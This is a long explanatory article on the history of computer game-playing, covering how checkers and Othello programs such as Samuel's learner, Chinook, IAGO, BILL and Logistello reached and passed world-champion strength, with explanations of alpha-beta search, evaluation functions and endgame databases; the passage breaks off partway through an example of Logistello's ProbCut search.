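# How computers went from weak to superhuman play in checkers, backgammon, Othello, shogi, Scrabble and bridge

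## What is the human range in a game, and how do the six games differ?

Computer programs have played board games since the early 1950s, beginning with a checkers program by the British computer scientist Christopher Strachey. The early programs lost to ordinary players, but by the end of the century programs were beating world champions at several games. This progress interests AI forecasters because games are among the few tasks where anyone can measure how long machines take to go from novice to superhuman play.

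Most examples of the human range come from chess and Go. *Range of human performance*, an index by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, lists pages on chess, Go, the video game StarCraft, the diagnosis of an eye disease, and draughts (checkers). It does not list backgammon, Othello, shogi (Japanese chess), Scrabble or bridge, though programmers have worked on all five for decades. Some of the six games use dice, tiles or cards, some hide part of the position from the players, and bridge is played with a partner.

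### The human range and five marks on it

The human range in a game runs from a beginner who knows the rules to the best living player. In chess, skill is measured by Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three points out of four. AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's of 2014, at 2882, which is more than ten steps of 200 points. The top of the range can also rise. AI Impacts thinks the record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players now learn from them.

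Five marks divide the climb.

1. First program: the earliest program that plays complete games by the rules.
2. Beginner: a program that holds its own against a person who has just learned the game.
3. Expert: a program that beats most serious tournament players.
4. First win over a champion: a program takes a game or a match from a reigning or recent champion.
5. Superhuman: a program is reliably stronger than the best human player, and more than one lucky result supports the claim.

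The crossing time is the number of years from the beginner mark to the superhuman mark. AI Impacts counts about 49 years for chess, from a 1957 program rated around 800 to Rybka in 2006.

Many accounts would say that chess computers passed the human range in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. AI Impacts puts the date nine years later, on the ground that winning the match does not make Deep Blue the stronger player overall. It uses the point when Rybka was rated 2902 on a Swedish list for chess computers, against 2851 for Kasparov, then the top-rated human. That comparison is also rough, because the two ratings come from separate lists, one for machines and one for people.

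The caution is needed because results from a few games can mislead. A program that wins only one game in ten against the champion still has a 65 per cent chance of winning at least once in ten games, and people will remember the win. They may also overestimate the player it beat. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, recount how Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a single game in 1962 from Robert Nealy, whom the press took for a master. Nealy had made a trivial mistake, and a year later he won a return match without losing a game. The belief that computers had conquered checkers persisted for decades afterwards.

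What counts as reliably stronger depends on the game. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, a glossary page on levels of machine ability, defines a superhuman program as one that always wins. Nobody always wins at backgammon, Scrabble or bridge, where a weaker player can win for an evening with good dice, tiles or cards, so a claim of superhuman play in those games has to rest on averages over many games. In checkers, the best players draw most of their games (33 of 39 in one 1992 title match), so even a clearly better program seldom wins.

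It is also hard to tell when computers reached the bottom of the human range, so estimates of how long they took to cross it are uncertain at both ends. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project to time machines' progress from the worst human play upward, found that for some tasks programmers had tested their programs only against experts, so the dates when they reached beginner and average play are hard to establish. AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), could date beginner play in checkers only to about 1956, on weak evidence, and warned that its data were somewhat unreliable.

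Victor Allis and colleagues made a similar distinction in 1990, long before AI Impacts. They forecast the year 2000 using a scale that separated programs equal to the best human from those definitely above the best human (reproduced in Hsu 2024, *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*). They expected checkers, Othello, Scrabble and backgammon programs to be above the best people by then, and bridge programs to be level with them.

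### The rules in brief

Checkers players move pieces diagonally on an 8 × 8 board. A piece moves only forward until it reaches the far side and becomes a king, which can also move backward. A player captures by jumping over an enemy piece, can make several jumps in one turn if the position allows, and must jump whenever possible. A player with no pieces or no legal move loses.

In Othello the players take turns placing two-coloured discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc has to trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A player who cannot do this passes. When neither can move, the player with more discs wins.

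Shogi resembles chess in that the aim is to checkmate the king. It is played on a 9 × 9 board with 40 pieces, most of which can promote on the three ranks nearest the opponent. The main difference from chess is that a player keeps the pieces he captures and, instead of moving a piece, can drop one on almost any empty square as his own. No piece is permanently lost, so the game does not simplify toward the end as chess and checkers do.

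Backgammon is a race in which two players roll dice and move 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track. The first to remove all their checkers from the board wins. A player who lands on a lone opposing checker sends it back to the start, but two or more checkers on the same space block the opponent from landing there. A win is worth one point, a gammon (the loser has removed no checkers) is worth two, and a rarer kind of win, the backgammon, is worth three. Either player may also offer to double the stakes, and an opponent who declines forfeits the game at its current stake.

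Each Scrabble player holds seven letter tiles drawn from a bag of 100 and spells interlocking words on a 15 × 15 board. The score for a play depends on its letters and the squares they cover, and a play that uses all seven tiles earns 50 extra points. Neither player sees the other's tiles.

In bridge, two pairs of partners compete, and each player holds 13 cards. The pairs first bid against each other in an auction to set the contract, which states how many of the 13 tricks the winning pair promises to win and which suit, if any, is trumps. Partners also use their bids to describe their hands to each other. One member of the winning pair, the declarer, then plays both of that pair's hands, with the partner's cards face up on the table.

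### How a program chooses a move

A ply is one move by one side. A program that looks two plies ahead considers each of its own moves and each reply. Programs can rarely follow every line of play to the end of the game, so they stop partway and apply an evaluation function, a formula or network that scores a position without playing it out. The simplest one for checkers subtracts the opponent's pieces from the program's own. Chinook, the strongest checkers program of the 1990s, added up 25 weighted features, with different weights for each of four phases of the game.

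In this example position, the program has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The scores below come from counting pieces, and higher scores favour the program.

| Program's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Worth to the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −1 | skipped | skipped | −1 at most |
| C | +2 | 0 | skipped | 0 at most |

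The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth +1, the lowest score among its replies. The program then turns to B, where the first reply scores −1. It can skip the other two replies because B is now worth at most −1, and A guarantees +1. The second reply to C rules out C in the same way. The program plays A after scoring six positions instead of nine, and scoring the other three could not have changed its choice.

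This is alpha-beta search, and how much work it saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had started with B and examined the opponent's best reply last each time, it would have scored all nine positions. If the program examines the best move first at every turn, the number of positions it scores falls to roughly twice the square root of the full count. With ten choices a turn, an eight-ply search then scores about 20,000 positions instead of 100 million. A program that orders its moves well can therefore search about twice as deep in the same time, which is why programmers have put so much effort into guessing the best move before the search begins.

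Dice make looking ahead much harder in backgammon. Two dice give 21 distinct rolls, and Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, puts the average number of legal plays for each at about 20, which makes about 400 branches per ply. Two plies come to some 175,000 lines and three to about 70 million, compared with 100 and 1,000 in a game with ten choices a turn. The program also has to average over the rolls, weighting each by its probability (1/18 for each of the 15 mixed rolls, 1/36 for each of the six doubles), and averaging allows fewer shortcuts than searching for the opponent's best reply. Tesauro judged deep search out of reach for backgammon even on the fastest supercomputers of the day, so a program had to judge positions well with little help from looking ahead.

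Programmers can build a good evaluation function from human knowledge by questioning experts, turning the answers into features and adjusting the weights, or by training a network on recorded expert games. Both methods pass on the experts' mistakes, and Tesauro points out that experts in Othello and backgammon had abandoned many firmly held beliefs within 20 years.

Another method is self-play, in which the program plays both sides and uses the results to correct its scores. Tesauro's backgammon network started with random weights, so it played at random. Its first games often lasted several hundred or even several thousand plies, compared with 50 or 60 when people play. It still improved, because even a random game has a winner, and that result is enough to start correcting the scores of the positions that led to it.

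A further problem in Scrabble and bridge is that a program cannot list the opponent's replies, because the opponent's tiles or cards are hidden. A common remedy is to generate many deals that fit what the program has seen, work through each one, and choose the move that does best on average.

### The six games side by side

| Game | Positions | Choices and length | Chance | Hidden information | Partners |
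|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | about 3 to 10 choices a turn | none | none | none |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | about 10 choices a turn, 58 plies | none | none | none |
| Backgammon | 10¹⁹ to over 10²⁰ | about 400 branches a ply, 50 to 60 plies | dice | none | none |
| Shogi | 6.55 × 10⁶⁸ | about 92 choices a turn, 115 plies | none | none | none |
| Scrabble | about 10¹⁵⁰ | varies with the tiles in hand and the words on the board | draw of tiles | opponent's tiles, order of the bag | none |
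| Bridge | 5.4 × 10²⁸ possible deals | an auction, then 52 cards | the deal | three hands in the auction, two in the play | yes |

These numbers differ in quality. Schaeffer and Lake calculated the checkers figure exactly, but it includes positions that no real game could reach; sensible restrictions bring it down to just under 10¹⁸. The Othello figures are estimates that *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) repeats from earlier work. For shogi, the old bounds ran from about 10⁶⁴ to 10⁶⁹. *High-Precision Estimation of the State-Space Complexity of Shogi* (Ishii and Tanaka, 2026) closed that gap by drawing five billion arrangements of the pieces at random and testing how many of them a legal game could reach. Schaeffer and Lake mention the Scrabble figure without deriving it. The bridge figure is calculated from the number of ways to deal 52 cards into four hands, so it counts starting points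 and is not comparable with the rest of its column. Once the cards are dealt, they can be played in fewer than 10⁴⁰ orders.

Estimates of the number of choices per turn in checkers differ. Tesauro quotes 8 to 10. Hsu puts the game tree, the branching record of possible play, at 10³¹ lines, which implies closer to 3 choices per turn over a game of about 70 plies. The rule that forces a player to jump probably explains much of the difference, since it often leaves only one legal move. By either estimate, checkers is far narrower than shogi, whose tree Hsu puts at 10²²⁶, against 10¹²³ for chess. *Natural Developments in Game Research*, which compares chess with shogi, identifies tree size as the most important difference between them for programmers.

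But size alone does not make a game hard. Schaeffer and Lake borrow an example from Allis and colleagues in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 Go board, and the first to fill 181 of the 361 squares wins. That game has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, more than any game in the table, yet the first player always wins, whatever moves the players make. Backgammon has about as many positions as checkers, but the dice make deep search, which worked so well for checkers programs, infeasible.

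## How did checkers programs get from Samuel's 1962 win to the 1994 world title?

Christopher Strachey finished his checkers program in February 1951 and first ran it that July, on the Pilot ACE computer at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. AI Impacts, which takes these dates from Wikipedia, counts it as the first attempt at the game but does not credit it with beginner-level play. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had his own program running in 1952 and described its basic method as quite similar to Strachey's. By 1955 he had a version that learned, and he demonstrated it on television on 24 February 1956.

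### How Samuel's program learned

Samuel preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate more on learning. His program looked at least three plies ahead, went further when a capture was pending, and usually took about 30 seconds a move. It scored the position at the end of each line of play by adding up weighted features, with the balance of pieces counting most. In his 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel tested two ways for the program to improve with practice.

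The simpler way was rote learning. The program saved positions it met in play, each with the score from its three-ply search. If a later search ended at a saved position, the program used the saved score instead of calculating a new one. That score already reflected a three-ply search, so the new search in effect reached six plies. The program then saved the new starting position with its six-ply score, and a later search that ended there would in effect reach nine.

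Rote learning caused a problem in won endings. Two kings nearly always beat one, so once the program had saved enough of these positions, every move scored as a win and it had no basis for choosing the one that would finish the game. Samuel solved this by reducing a score slightly for every ply it was passed back, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one. To save space on the tape, the program deleted positions that its searches had stopped using. The tape held about 53,000 positions by 1959. The program now opened well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved, and Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions there. He rated it a better-than-average novice and "definitely not an expert."

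The second method adjusted the weights in the scoring formula, so that what the program learned from one position also applied to positions it had not seen before. On each turn, the program compared the score it had given the board on its previous turn with the score its search now produced. Suppose the first was +2 and the second +5. The later score came from looking further into the game, so +2 was probably too low, and the program increased the weights of the features that had favoured it. If the later score was lower, it reduced them. Temporal-difference learning, which Tesauro used for backgammon, developed from this idea.

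Samuel did not let the program change how it scored the piece balance. If it could have changed all of its scoring, it might have made its scores agree perfectly by counting something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, which Samuel named Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights as it played and could replace weak features, using 16 at a time from a list of 38. Beta kept the same formula for a whole game and took over Alpha's formula whenever Alpha won. The program recorded a black mark each time Alpha lost, and after three it usually set Alpha's largest weight to zero to force the search for better weights out of a dead end.

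The first 28 practice games were erratic, with Alpha winning 16 and losing 12. Some fairly good amateurs who tried the program along the way found it "tricky but beatable." By the end people described it as a better-than-average player, although it still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king sat in a double corner. After Samuel made the learning steadier, Alpha won 18 of another 28 games, lost four and drew six.

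These trials help date when the program passed the beginner level. AI Impacts relied mainly on the 1956 television demonstration and a rise in IBM's share price, and could say with confidence only that this happened before 1961. Samuel's paper lowers that limit to 1959. The evidence is still his own report of what a few unnamed players thought, but those players had at least played the program.

The weighted sum gave each feature the same weight whatever else was on the board. Control of the back row, for example, matters much more when the opponent is about to get a king, and more practice could not teach the program this. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel replaced the sum with "signature tables", which built on a proposal by Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT. In the first version, each feature was +1 if it favoured the program,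 −1 if it favoured the opponent, and 0 if it favoured neither. A table held a separate learned value for each of the 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations of five related features. Later versions fed the results of several small tables into larger ones.

The program filled the tables from about 250,000 positions in master games. At each position it credited the table entries that matched the master's move and debited those that matched the alternatives. Samuel measured the result by counting the alternatives that the program rated below the master's move (L) and those it rated as high or higher (H), then calculating (L − H)/(L + H). The signature tables reached 0.48 after some 174,000 positions, which means they rated the master's move above about 74 per cent of the alternatives. The weighted sum levelled off at 0.26, or about 63 per cent. Samuel estimated that with the tables the program would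 choose an acceptable move 64 per cent of the time without looking ahead. He also wrote that it still could not outplay the best human players.

### The game against Nealey

The 1962 game came about because Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who were editing the first anthology of AI research, wanted the program's best game for an appendix. The program played Robert Nealey (Nealy in some accounts), a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM's research newsletter called him a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players.

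Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist who later led the University of Alberta's Chinook project, checked these claims for his 1997 book, and the university's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints his findings. Nealey won the state title only in 1966, four years after the game. No recognised master had ever won that title, and Nealey had not entered the leading tournaments. He seems to have earned his reputation by beating local players.

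The game was also weaker than its fame suggests. By Nealey's account, the first 16 moves mostly followed published play. Then he moved his last guard off the back row, which gave the program a free king. In the 1990s, Chinook rated the game a draw until that move and needed only an 11-ply search to find a forced win after it. Nine moves later Samuel's program made a serious mistake, which Samuel praised in his notes as a masterstroke. Nealey could have got a king and drawn, but he missed the chance. He later wrote that the machine had played a perfect ending. Schaeffer disagrees with nearly all of Nealey's account.

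Nealey's losing move may have been an easier mistake to make than Schaeffer allows. Brainwagon, a hobbyist's blog, reports that a home-made checkers program searched the position to 18 plies and chose the same move. Chinook had the advantage of stored endgame results.

Nealey won the 1963 return match, played by mail over more than five months, with one win and five draws. There are two accounts of the program's games against the very best players. Samuel reported that in 1965 Walter Hellman, the world champion, won all four of their games by mail but drew one hurried game across the board, and that K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, had since beaten the program twice. Schaeffer wrote that Samuel took the program to the 1966 world championship match between Hellman and Derek Oldbury, which IBM was sponsoring, and that it lost four games to each of them "rather easily." These may well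 be separate events, since the dates and the number of games differ. Neither account records a win by the program, so IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* is too favorable in calling the program's later record against people "mixed".

Samuel never claimed to have solved checkers, but by the late 1970s magazines were calling computers unbeatable at it. Because of this belief, researchers moved to chess and largely left checkers alone for 25 years. In 1992 Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency why it had rejected his request to fund checkers research. The official asked in reply whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

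In the meantime, Eric Jensen and Tom Truscott at Duke University wrote a checkers program that beat Samuel's in a two-game match on 7 May 1977. In *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match*, Samuel (1977) credited them with fine work. The result is weak evidence of progress against people, since Samuel's side used a 1970 version of his program. Jensen and Truscott thought their program was about the tenth-best player in the world, but they never got a match against the champion, Marion Tinsley, to test this.

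### How Chinook chose its moves

Schaeffer's group began work on Chinook in 1989. The program combined a deep search, an evaluation function, a library of openings and endgame databases.

Chinook ran an alpha-beta search on several processors. In the 1992 match it looked at least 19 plies ahead on average and followed interesting lines much further, whereas Samuel's program had started from a minimum of three plies. The 1994 version searched at least two plies deeper than the 1992 version. At these depths Chinook hardly ever missed a tactical trick, and the openings and long-term judgement decided its games against the strongest players.

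The evaluation function was a weighted sum, much like the one in Samuel's 1959 program, which was famous for learning, but the team set the weights by hand. None of the automatic methods they tried, including neural networks, matched hand tuning. Hand tuning was slow and prone to error. A revised version built before the 1992 match scored only 53.5 per cent against the previous one, and the program then lost its first two matches at the US Open, a week before it was due to play Tinsley. One of those losses exposed a serious, long-standing mistake in the code.

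Organisers choose the first three moves of a serious checkers game at random from 144 permitted openings, so a player has to prepare for all of them. Chinook's opening library was its weakest part in 1992. It lost game 5 that year after following a published line that experts considered poor. For 1994 the team acquired a much larger library from Martin Bryant, the author of a commercial checkers program, and spent months checking its positions, searching each to at least 19 plies. They corrected several hundred, mostly ones where the books had missed a draw.

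The endgame databases were the greatest departure from earlier programs. A database lists every position with a given number of pieces and stores whether perfect play makes it a win, a loss or a draw for the player to move. The program works these results out backward from finished games:

1. Mark every position in which the player to move has no legal move as a loss.
2. Mark a position as a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
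3. Mark a position as a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass changes nothing. The positions still unmarked are draws, because neither player can force a win.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the databases for fewer pieces have to be built first. Ordinary pieces can become kings but kings never change back, so the team completed the endings with the most kings before the others. In 1989 Chinook's databases held all positions with up to four pieces, about 7 million. By 1992 they held about 40 billion, covering every ending with seven pieces or fewer and some with eight, and by the 1994 match they held 148 billion. The complete set for eight pieces or fewer has 444 billion.

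Chinook's endgame databases helped it long before the endgame, because its search often reached a stored position within a few moves of the start. In the first game of the 1992 match, for example, Chinook's evaluation put it more than half a checker behind, and Schaeffer writes in *Man Versus Machine*, his diary of the match, that he was sure it would lose. The program then found a way to reach an ending it had stored as a draw, three kings and a checker against two kings and two checkers. Tinsley, who had forgotten about that database, declined three offers of a draw and played on but could not win. Chinook had been lucky not to lose, because the team discovered after the match that some of the stored results behind this draw were wrong, and they corrected the errors before 1994.

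In drawn positions, Chinook also searched for the draw that gave its opponent the most chances to go wrong. In April 1994 it beat Oldbury, by then the official world champion, with three wins, no losses and nine draws. It had announced a draw in each of the three games before going on to win them.

### Chinook against Tinsley

Tinsley, a mathematics professor and Baptist minister, had dominated checkers for longer than anyone has dominated chess. From 1950 until his death in 1995 he lost seven games, two of them to Chinook (Schaeffer, 1996, *Marion Tinsley*). He finished alone in first place in every tournament he entered except his last, in which he tied with Chinook and his protégé Don Lafferty. In his 1989 title defence he beat Paul Davis by nine wins to none, with 23 draws.

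Chinook earned the right to challenge Tinsley for the world title by finishing second to him, unbeaten, at the 1990 US championship. The American and English checkers federations refused to let a computer play for a human title. Tinsley, who was bored with human opponents playing for draws, resigned the title and signed a contract to play Chinook anyway. The federations responded by creating a separate man-machine championship.

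In one game of an exhibition match that December, Tinsley saw much further ahead than Chinook. When Schaeffer made the program's tenth move, Tinsley immediately told him he would regret it. Chinook's 20-ply search had rated its own position as better. Chinook lost the game, and Tinsley's notes showed that by his next move he had worked out the win to the end. Chinook would have had to search about 60 plies ahead to find that its tenth move lost.

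| Date | Event | Opponent | Chinook's wins | Chinook's losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | US championship | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| December 1990 | Exhibition match | Tinsley | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| August 1992 | Title match, London | Tinsley | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| July 1994 | Practice match | Lafferty | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| August 1994 | US championship | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| August 1994 | Title match, Boston | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 6 |
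| August 1994 | First title defence | Lafferty | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| January 1995 | Second title defence | Lafferty | 1 | 0 | 31 |

The 1992 match was closer than Schaeffer had expected. He had publicly predicted that Chinook would lose 4–0 or 5–1, and privately he feared worse. Chinook won two games and lost four, one of them by forfeit in a drawn position. But Tinsley also missed a win in game 7, and did not accept this until the next morning.

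The rematch began in Boston on 15 August 1994. The first six games were draws, although Tinsley came close to losing the second. According to the University of Alberta's *Chinook vs. Tinsley*, Tinsley said a minute before game 7 that he had slept badly and wanted to see a doctor. The next morning, 18 August, he resigned the match and the title on health grounds, and under the organisers' rules the title passed to Chinook. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995.

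### Was Chinook superhuman in 1994?

Chinook won the 1994 title without winning a game in the match. In an article written on the opening day and published three years later, James Propp still called Chinook the second-best player in the world and Tinsley indisputably the best (Propp (1997), in *Chinook*). Six draws were not enough to change that ranking. At the 1992 draw rate of 85 per cent, the chance that all ten of their 1994 games, including the four at the US championship, would be draws was still about one in five. Over the five meetings in the table, Tinsley won five games, Chinook won two and they drew 60.

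Some evidence suggests that Chinook had caught up with Tinsley by 1994. It searched deeper than in 1992 and had far better openings. Tinsley had won nine of 32 games against his human challenger in 1989, but he won only four of 39 against Chinook in 1992 and none in 1994. The comparison is complicated by his age and health, since he was 67 in 1994 and, as it turned out, seriously ill. Schaeffer reports that knowledgeable players thought Tinsley was as strong as ever, but also that in old age he did only as much as he needed to win an event, which makes his draws harder to interpret.

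Schaeffer has not claimed that the 1994 match proved Chinook better than Tinsley. In 1996 he wrote that Tinsley remained undefeated over the board, and Schaeffer (2019), in *World Checkers Champion*, calls the victory bittersweet and says that Chinook won the match by forfeit. The University of Alberta's project timeline, *Project Milestones*, attributes the win to "human frailty." AI Impacts dates superhuman play to 1994 but says only that Chinook appears to have been close to as good as the best player that year.

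The second defence against Lafferty does not settle the question either, because Chinook won by a single game out of 32 and their 1994 title match was drawn with one win each. Across the three matches in the table, Chinook won two games against Lafferty, lost one and drew 67.

Chinook's wider record is better evidence. In 1994 and 1995 it played 152 games against masters and grandmasters and 44 tournament games against commercial programs, and lost one of them. In 1992 it had lost seven of 99. After Tinsley's death its rating was 80 points above that of the next player, Ron King, whom it had beaten seven times without a loss. It then won the 1996 US championship by a wide margin and retired. By that point its own team at the University of Alberta considered it much stronger than any human, and the ratings and tournament results support that judgement.

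The year 1996 is therefore a safer date for superhuman play than 1994, although Chinook met the standard partly because the best living player in 1996 was weaker than Tinsley. Nobody can now say whether the 1994 program would have beaten a healthy Tinsley over 20 games, though the proof that Schaeffer's group completed in 2007 gives a program a way to play that cannot lose. The choice of date matters little for the crossing time, because it adds two years to a period of nearly four decades whose start is uncertain by about as much.

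## How did Othello programs overtake the world champion by 1997?

Othello is much younger than checkers. Goro Hasegawa's version went on sale in Japan in 1973, and the first world championship and the first published Othello programs both came in 1977. By 1980 a program had beaten the reigning world champion in a single game, but no champion played a full match against a strong program until 1997.

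### The Northwestern tournament

The single win came at a tournament for people and machines at Northwestern University, near Chicago. The eight entrants were Hiroshi Inoue of Japan, the world champion; Jonathan Cerf, the United States champion; and six programs. One of the programs, The Moor, beat Inoue. In *The intelligent gamer*, Levy (1984), whose London company wrote The Moor, called this the first loss by a reigning world champion to a computer in a game of pure skill. The checkers record is consistent with this claim, since Samuel's program never beat Walter Hellman.

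Levy dates the game to 19 June 1981. The day and month may be right, but the year is wrong. Paul Rosenbloom of Carnegie Mellon University, who entered a program called IAGO in the same tournament, puts the event in June 1980 in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (1982). He says that he took an improved IAGO to a second tournament, in Santa Cruz, in January 1981. Inoue was also no longer champion by June 1981, because Cerf had won the 1980 title.

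IAGO lost to both human players, Inoue (21–43) and Cerf, and finished fifth. Inoue and Cerf each lost one game to a program, so programs could already beat the champions occasionally, but single losses are little evidence of who would have won a longer match.

### Why a lead in discs misleads

Rosenbloom calls counting discs, the obvious way to score an Othello position, "a miserable failure." His example is IAGO's game against The Moor at Santa Cruz, in which The Moor led by 32 discs to 2 after 30 moves but lost 13–51.

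Discs keep changing colour until the last few moves, so a lead at the halfway point can easily disappear. A large lead can even do harm, because every move must trap opposing discs, and an opponent with only two discs on the board leaves almost nothing to trap. In its game against IAGO, The Moor soon had so few moves that IAGO could leave it with only bad ones.

Bad moves usually give up a corner. No move can flip a corner disc, because no line has squares on both sides of it. The disc also protects neighbours of the same colour along the edge. A player normally needs an enemy disc near a corner to take it, so good players avoid the X-square, the square diagonally next to an empty corner, unless they have nothing better.

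At Northwestern, IAGO gave each square a fixed value, high for corners and low for X-squares, and added up the values of the squares each side held. This method ignores mobility, a player's freedom to choose among moves. Near the end of its game against Inoue, IAGO had no legal move while he played six times in a row.

Simply holding few discs does not work either. Rosenbloom shows a position in which Black has 7 discs to White's 39 but only two legal moves, both of which give White a corner.

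### How IAGO scored a position

For Santa Cruz, Rosenbloom built a new evaluation function from mobility and stable discs, which are discs that the opponent can never flip:

score = E × edge stability + 36 × internal stability + C × current mobility + 99 × potential mobility

Each of the four measures ran from −1,000 to +1,000, and the weights E and C grew as the game went on. At move 30, E was about 499 and C was 105, so a clear advantage on the edges outweighed the other three measures combined.

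IAGO looked up edge stability in a table computed before play began. The table held a value for each of the 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements of an edge, whose eight squares can each be empty, black or white. The calculation started from full edges, where no disc can change colour any more, and worked back by removing discs. At each step it weighted the possible moves on the edge by the estimated chance that a player could make them. The values were estimates, whereas Chinook's endgame databases held exact results.

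IAGO measured current mobility by counting the moves open to each side, giving half weight to squares that both could use. If p is the program's count and o the opponent's, the measure is 1,000 × (p − o)/(p + o + 2). Counts of 4 and 1 give 428, while counts of 15 and 11 give 142. The first lead is smaller but scores higher because an opponent with one move has no choice, while one with 11 still has plenty.

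Potential mobility estimated a player's future moves by counting the opponent's discs next to empty squares, since each of those discs could become a target. In the championship game that Rosenbloom analysed most closely, a peak in potential mobility came before every advantage in legal moves.

IAGO searched to an average depth of 6.3 plies and played the last 15 moves or so perfectly by searching to the end of the game. It won all eight of its games at Santa Cruz against a field of 20 programs. Rosenbloom admits that one win was a fluke, because a program called Aldaron had a certain 34–30 victory but chose the wrong move with two squares left.

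Fast hardware did not decide these tournaments. Programs running on microcomputers took second through seventh place at Santa Cruz, and the two worst programs at Northwestern searched deeper than the better ones.

### Was IAGO as good as a champion?

Cerf, by then the world champion, wrote after Santa Cruz that the top programs were "now equal (if not superior) to the best human players." When Rosenbloom tried to arrange a match with him, Cerf replied that his schedule was very full and that he would make sure it stayed that way.

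Rosenbloom therefore compared IAGO's choices with those of Cerf and his opponent, Takuya Mimura, in the two games of the 1980 world championship match. IAGO matched half of their first 45 moves. He points out that this figure is hard to interpret, because a mismatch could mean that IAGO was the better player. The program also misjudged two of Cerf's moves so badly that Rosenbloom left them out of the analysis.

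The last 15 moves give firmer evidence, because IAGO could solve them exactly. The two finalists lost an average of 1.6 discs per move in that stretch. So IAGO was already better than the champions at finishing a game, but its strength against them over a whole game remained untested.

### BILL and the use of patterns

Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan wrote the program BILL to fix IAGO's weaknesses. Leouski (1995), in *Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Othello*, lists four of them: IAGO used few features, treated them as independent, used weights Rosenbloom chose by judgement, and applied one evaluation function to the whole game.

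BILL replaced much of the calculation with tables. Its edge table covered all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arrangements of the eight edge squares and the two neighbouring X-squares, so the program could immediately detect whether an X-square disc endangered the corner. IAGO needed a small extra search to work this out. In all, BILL could recognise hundreds of thousands of patterns, each in a single lookup. Fabien Letouzey, a games programmer, wrote in *Computer Checkers / Pattern based evaluations* that he regarded BILL as the key step because it used patterns for every feature in the evaluation.

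Lee and Mahajan also stopped setting weights by hand. In *A pattern classification approach to evaluation function learning* (1988), they used Bayesian learning to combine the features into an estimated probability of winning. They took positions from 3,000 games played by an earlier version of BILL, divided them into won and lost, and measured the typical feature values in each group.

As a simplified example with one feature, suppose the mobility score averages +3 in won positions and −3 in lost ones, with a standard deviation of 3 in both groups, and that wins and losses are equally common. A score of +2 is then about 3.8 times as common among won positions as among lost ones, so the estimated chance of winning is 3.8/4.8, or 79 per cent. With several features, the method also measures how they vary together, so it does not double-count features that carry nearly the same information.

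BILL learned a separate function for every move from the 25th to the 48th. The 3,000 games it learned from limited the quality of its estimates, but Leouski reports that the program completely surpassed IAGO.

Myron Souris, who compiled notes on Othello for an internet puzzle archive in about 1992, records that BILL 3.0 beat Brian Rose, the highest-rated American player, by 56 discs to 8. BILL searched about eight plies in the middlegame and could solve endings with 13 to 15 empty squares. Souris thought the best programs "may have reached or surpassed" the best people, but one game against a national leader was too little evidence to show whether they had.

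### Logistello's patterns

Michael Buro began work on Logistello in Germany in 1991, as part of his doctoral research at the University of Paderborn, and continued at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, New Jersey. According to Buro (2002), in *LOGISTELLO*, the program's evaluation used these patterns of squares:

- every row and column
- diagonals of four to eight squares
- blocks of 3 × 3 and 2 × 5 squares in the corners
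- each edge with its two X-squares

Logistello's tables held one weight for every arrangement of discs in each pattern. To score a position, the program added the weights for the patterns on the board and a simple measure of parity, which concerns who will get the last move. It used separate tables for different stages of the game, with more than a million weights in total.

Buro fitted the weights by linear regression. If the weights for a position add up to +6 discs but that side wins the game by 10, the error is 4. Regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors over all the training positions. Logistello eventually had 17 million of them.

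In earlier versions, Buro had estimated the tables separately and then combined them. But the patterns overlap, so a corner disc belongs to a row, a column, a diagonal and the corner blocks, and separate estimates can't divide its value among them. The new method of March 1997 allowed for these overlaps, and Buro reports that it made the program considerably stronger. That July he also generated rare positions to fill gaps in the tables, because an arrangement that never appears in the training games gets no useful weight.

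Temporal-difference learning was less successful in Othello at the time. Leouski used it to train a neural network from random weights over nearly 15,000 games. At its best, the network won 54 of 60 games against an ordinary Othello program, and he rated its play as intermediate. An earlier network had learned that corners were valuable but kept giving them away by moving to X-squares too soon.

### ProbCut

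Alpha-beta search skips only lines that cannot affect the choice of move. In 1994 Buro added a riskier shortcut, ProbCut, which skips lines that probably will not affect it. ProbCut works because a shallow search usually gives a score close to that of a deeper one. The programmer can measure the typical difference by comparing the two scores on many positions.

Suppose Logistello has found a move worth +2 discs (an invented figure) and is checking whether another move is better.

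1. A four-ply search gives the other move a score of −6.
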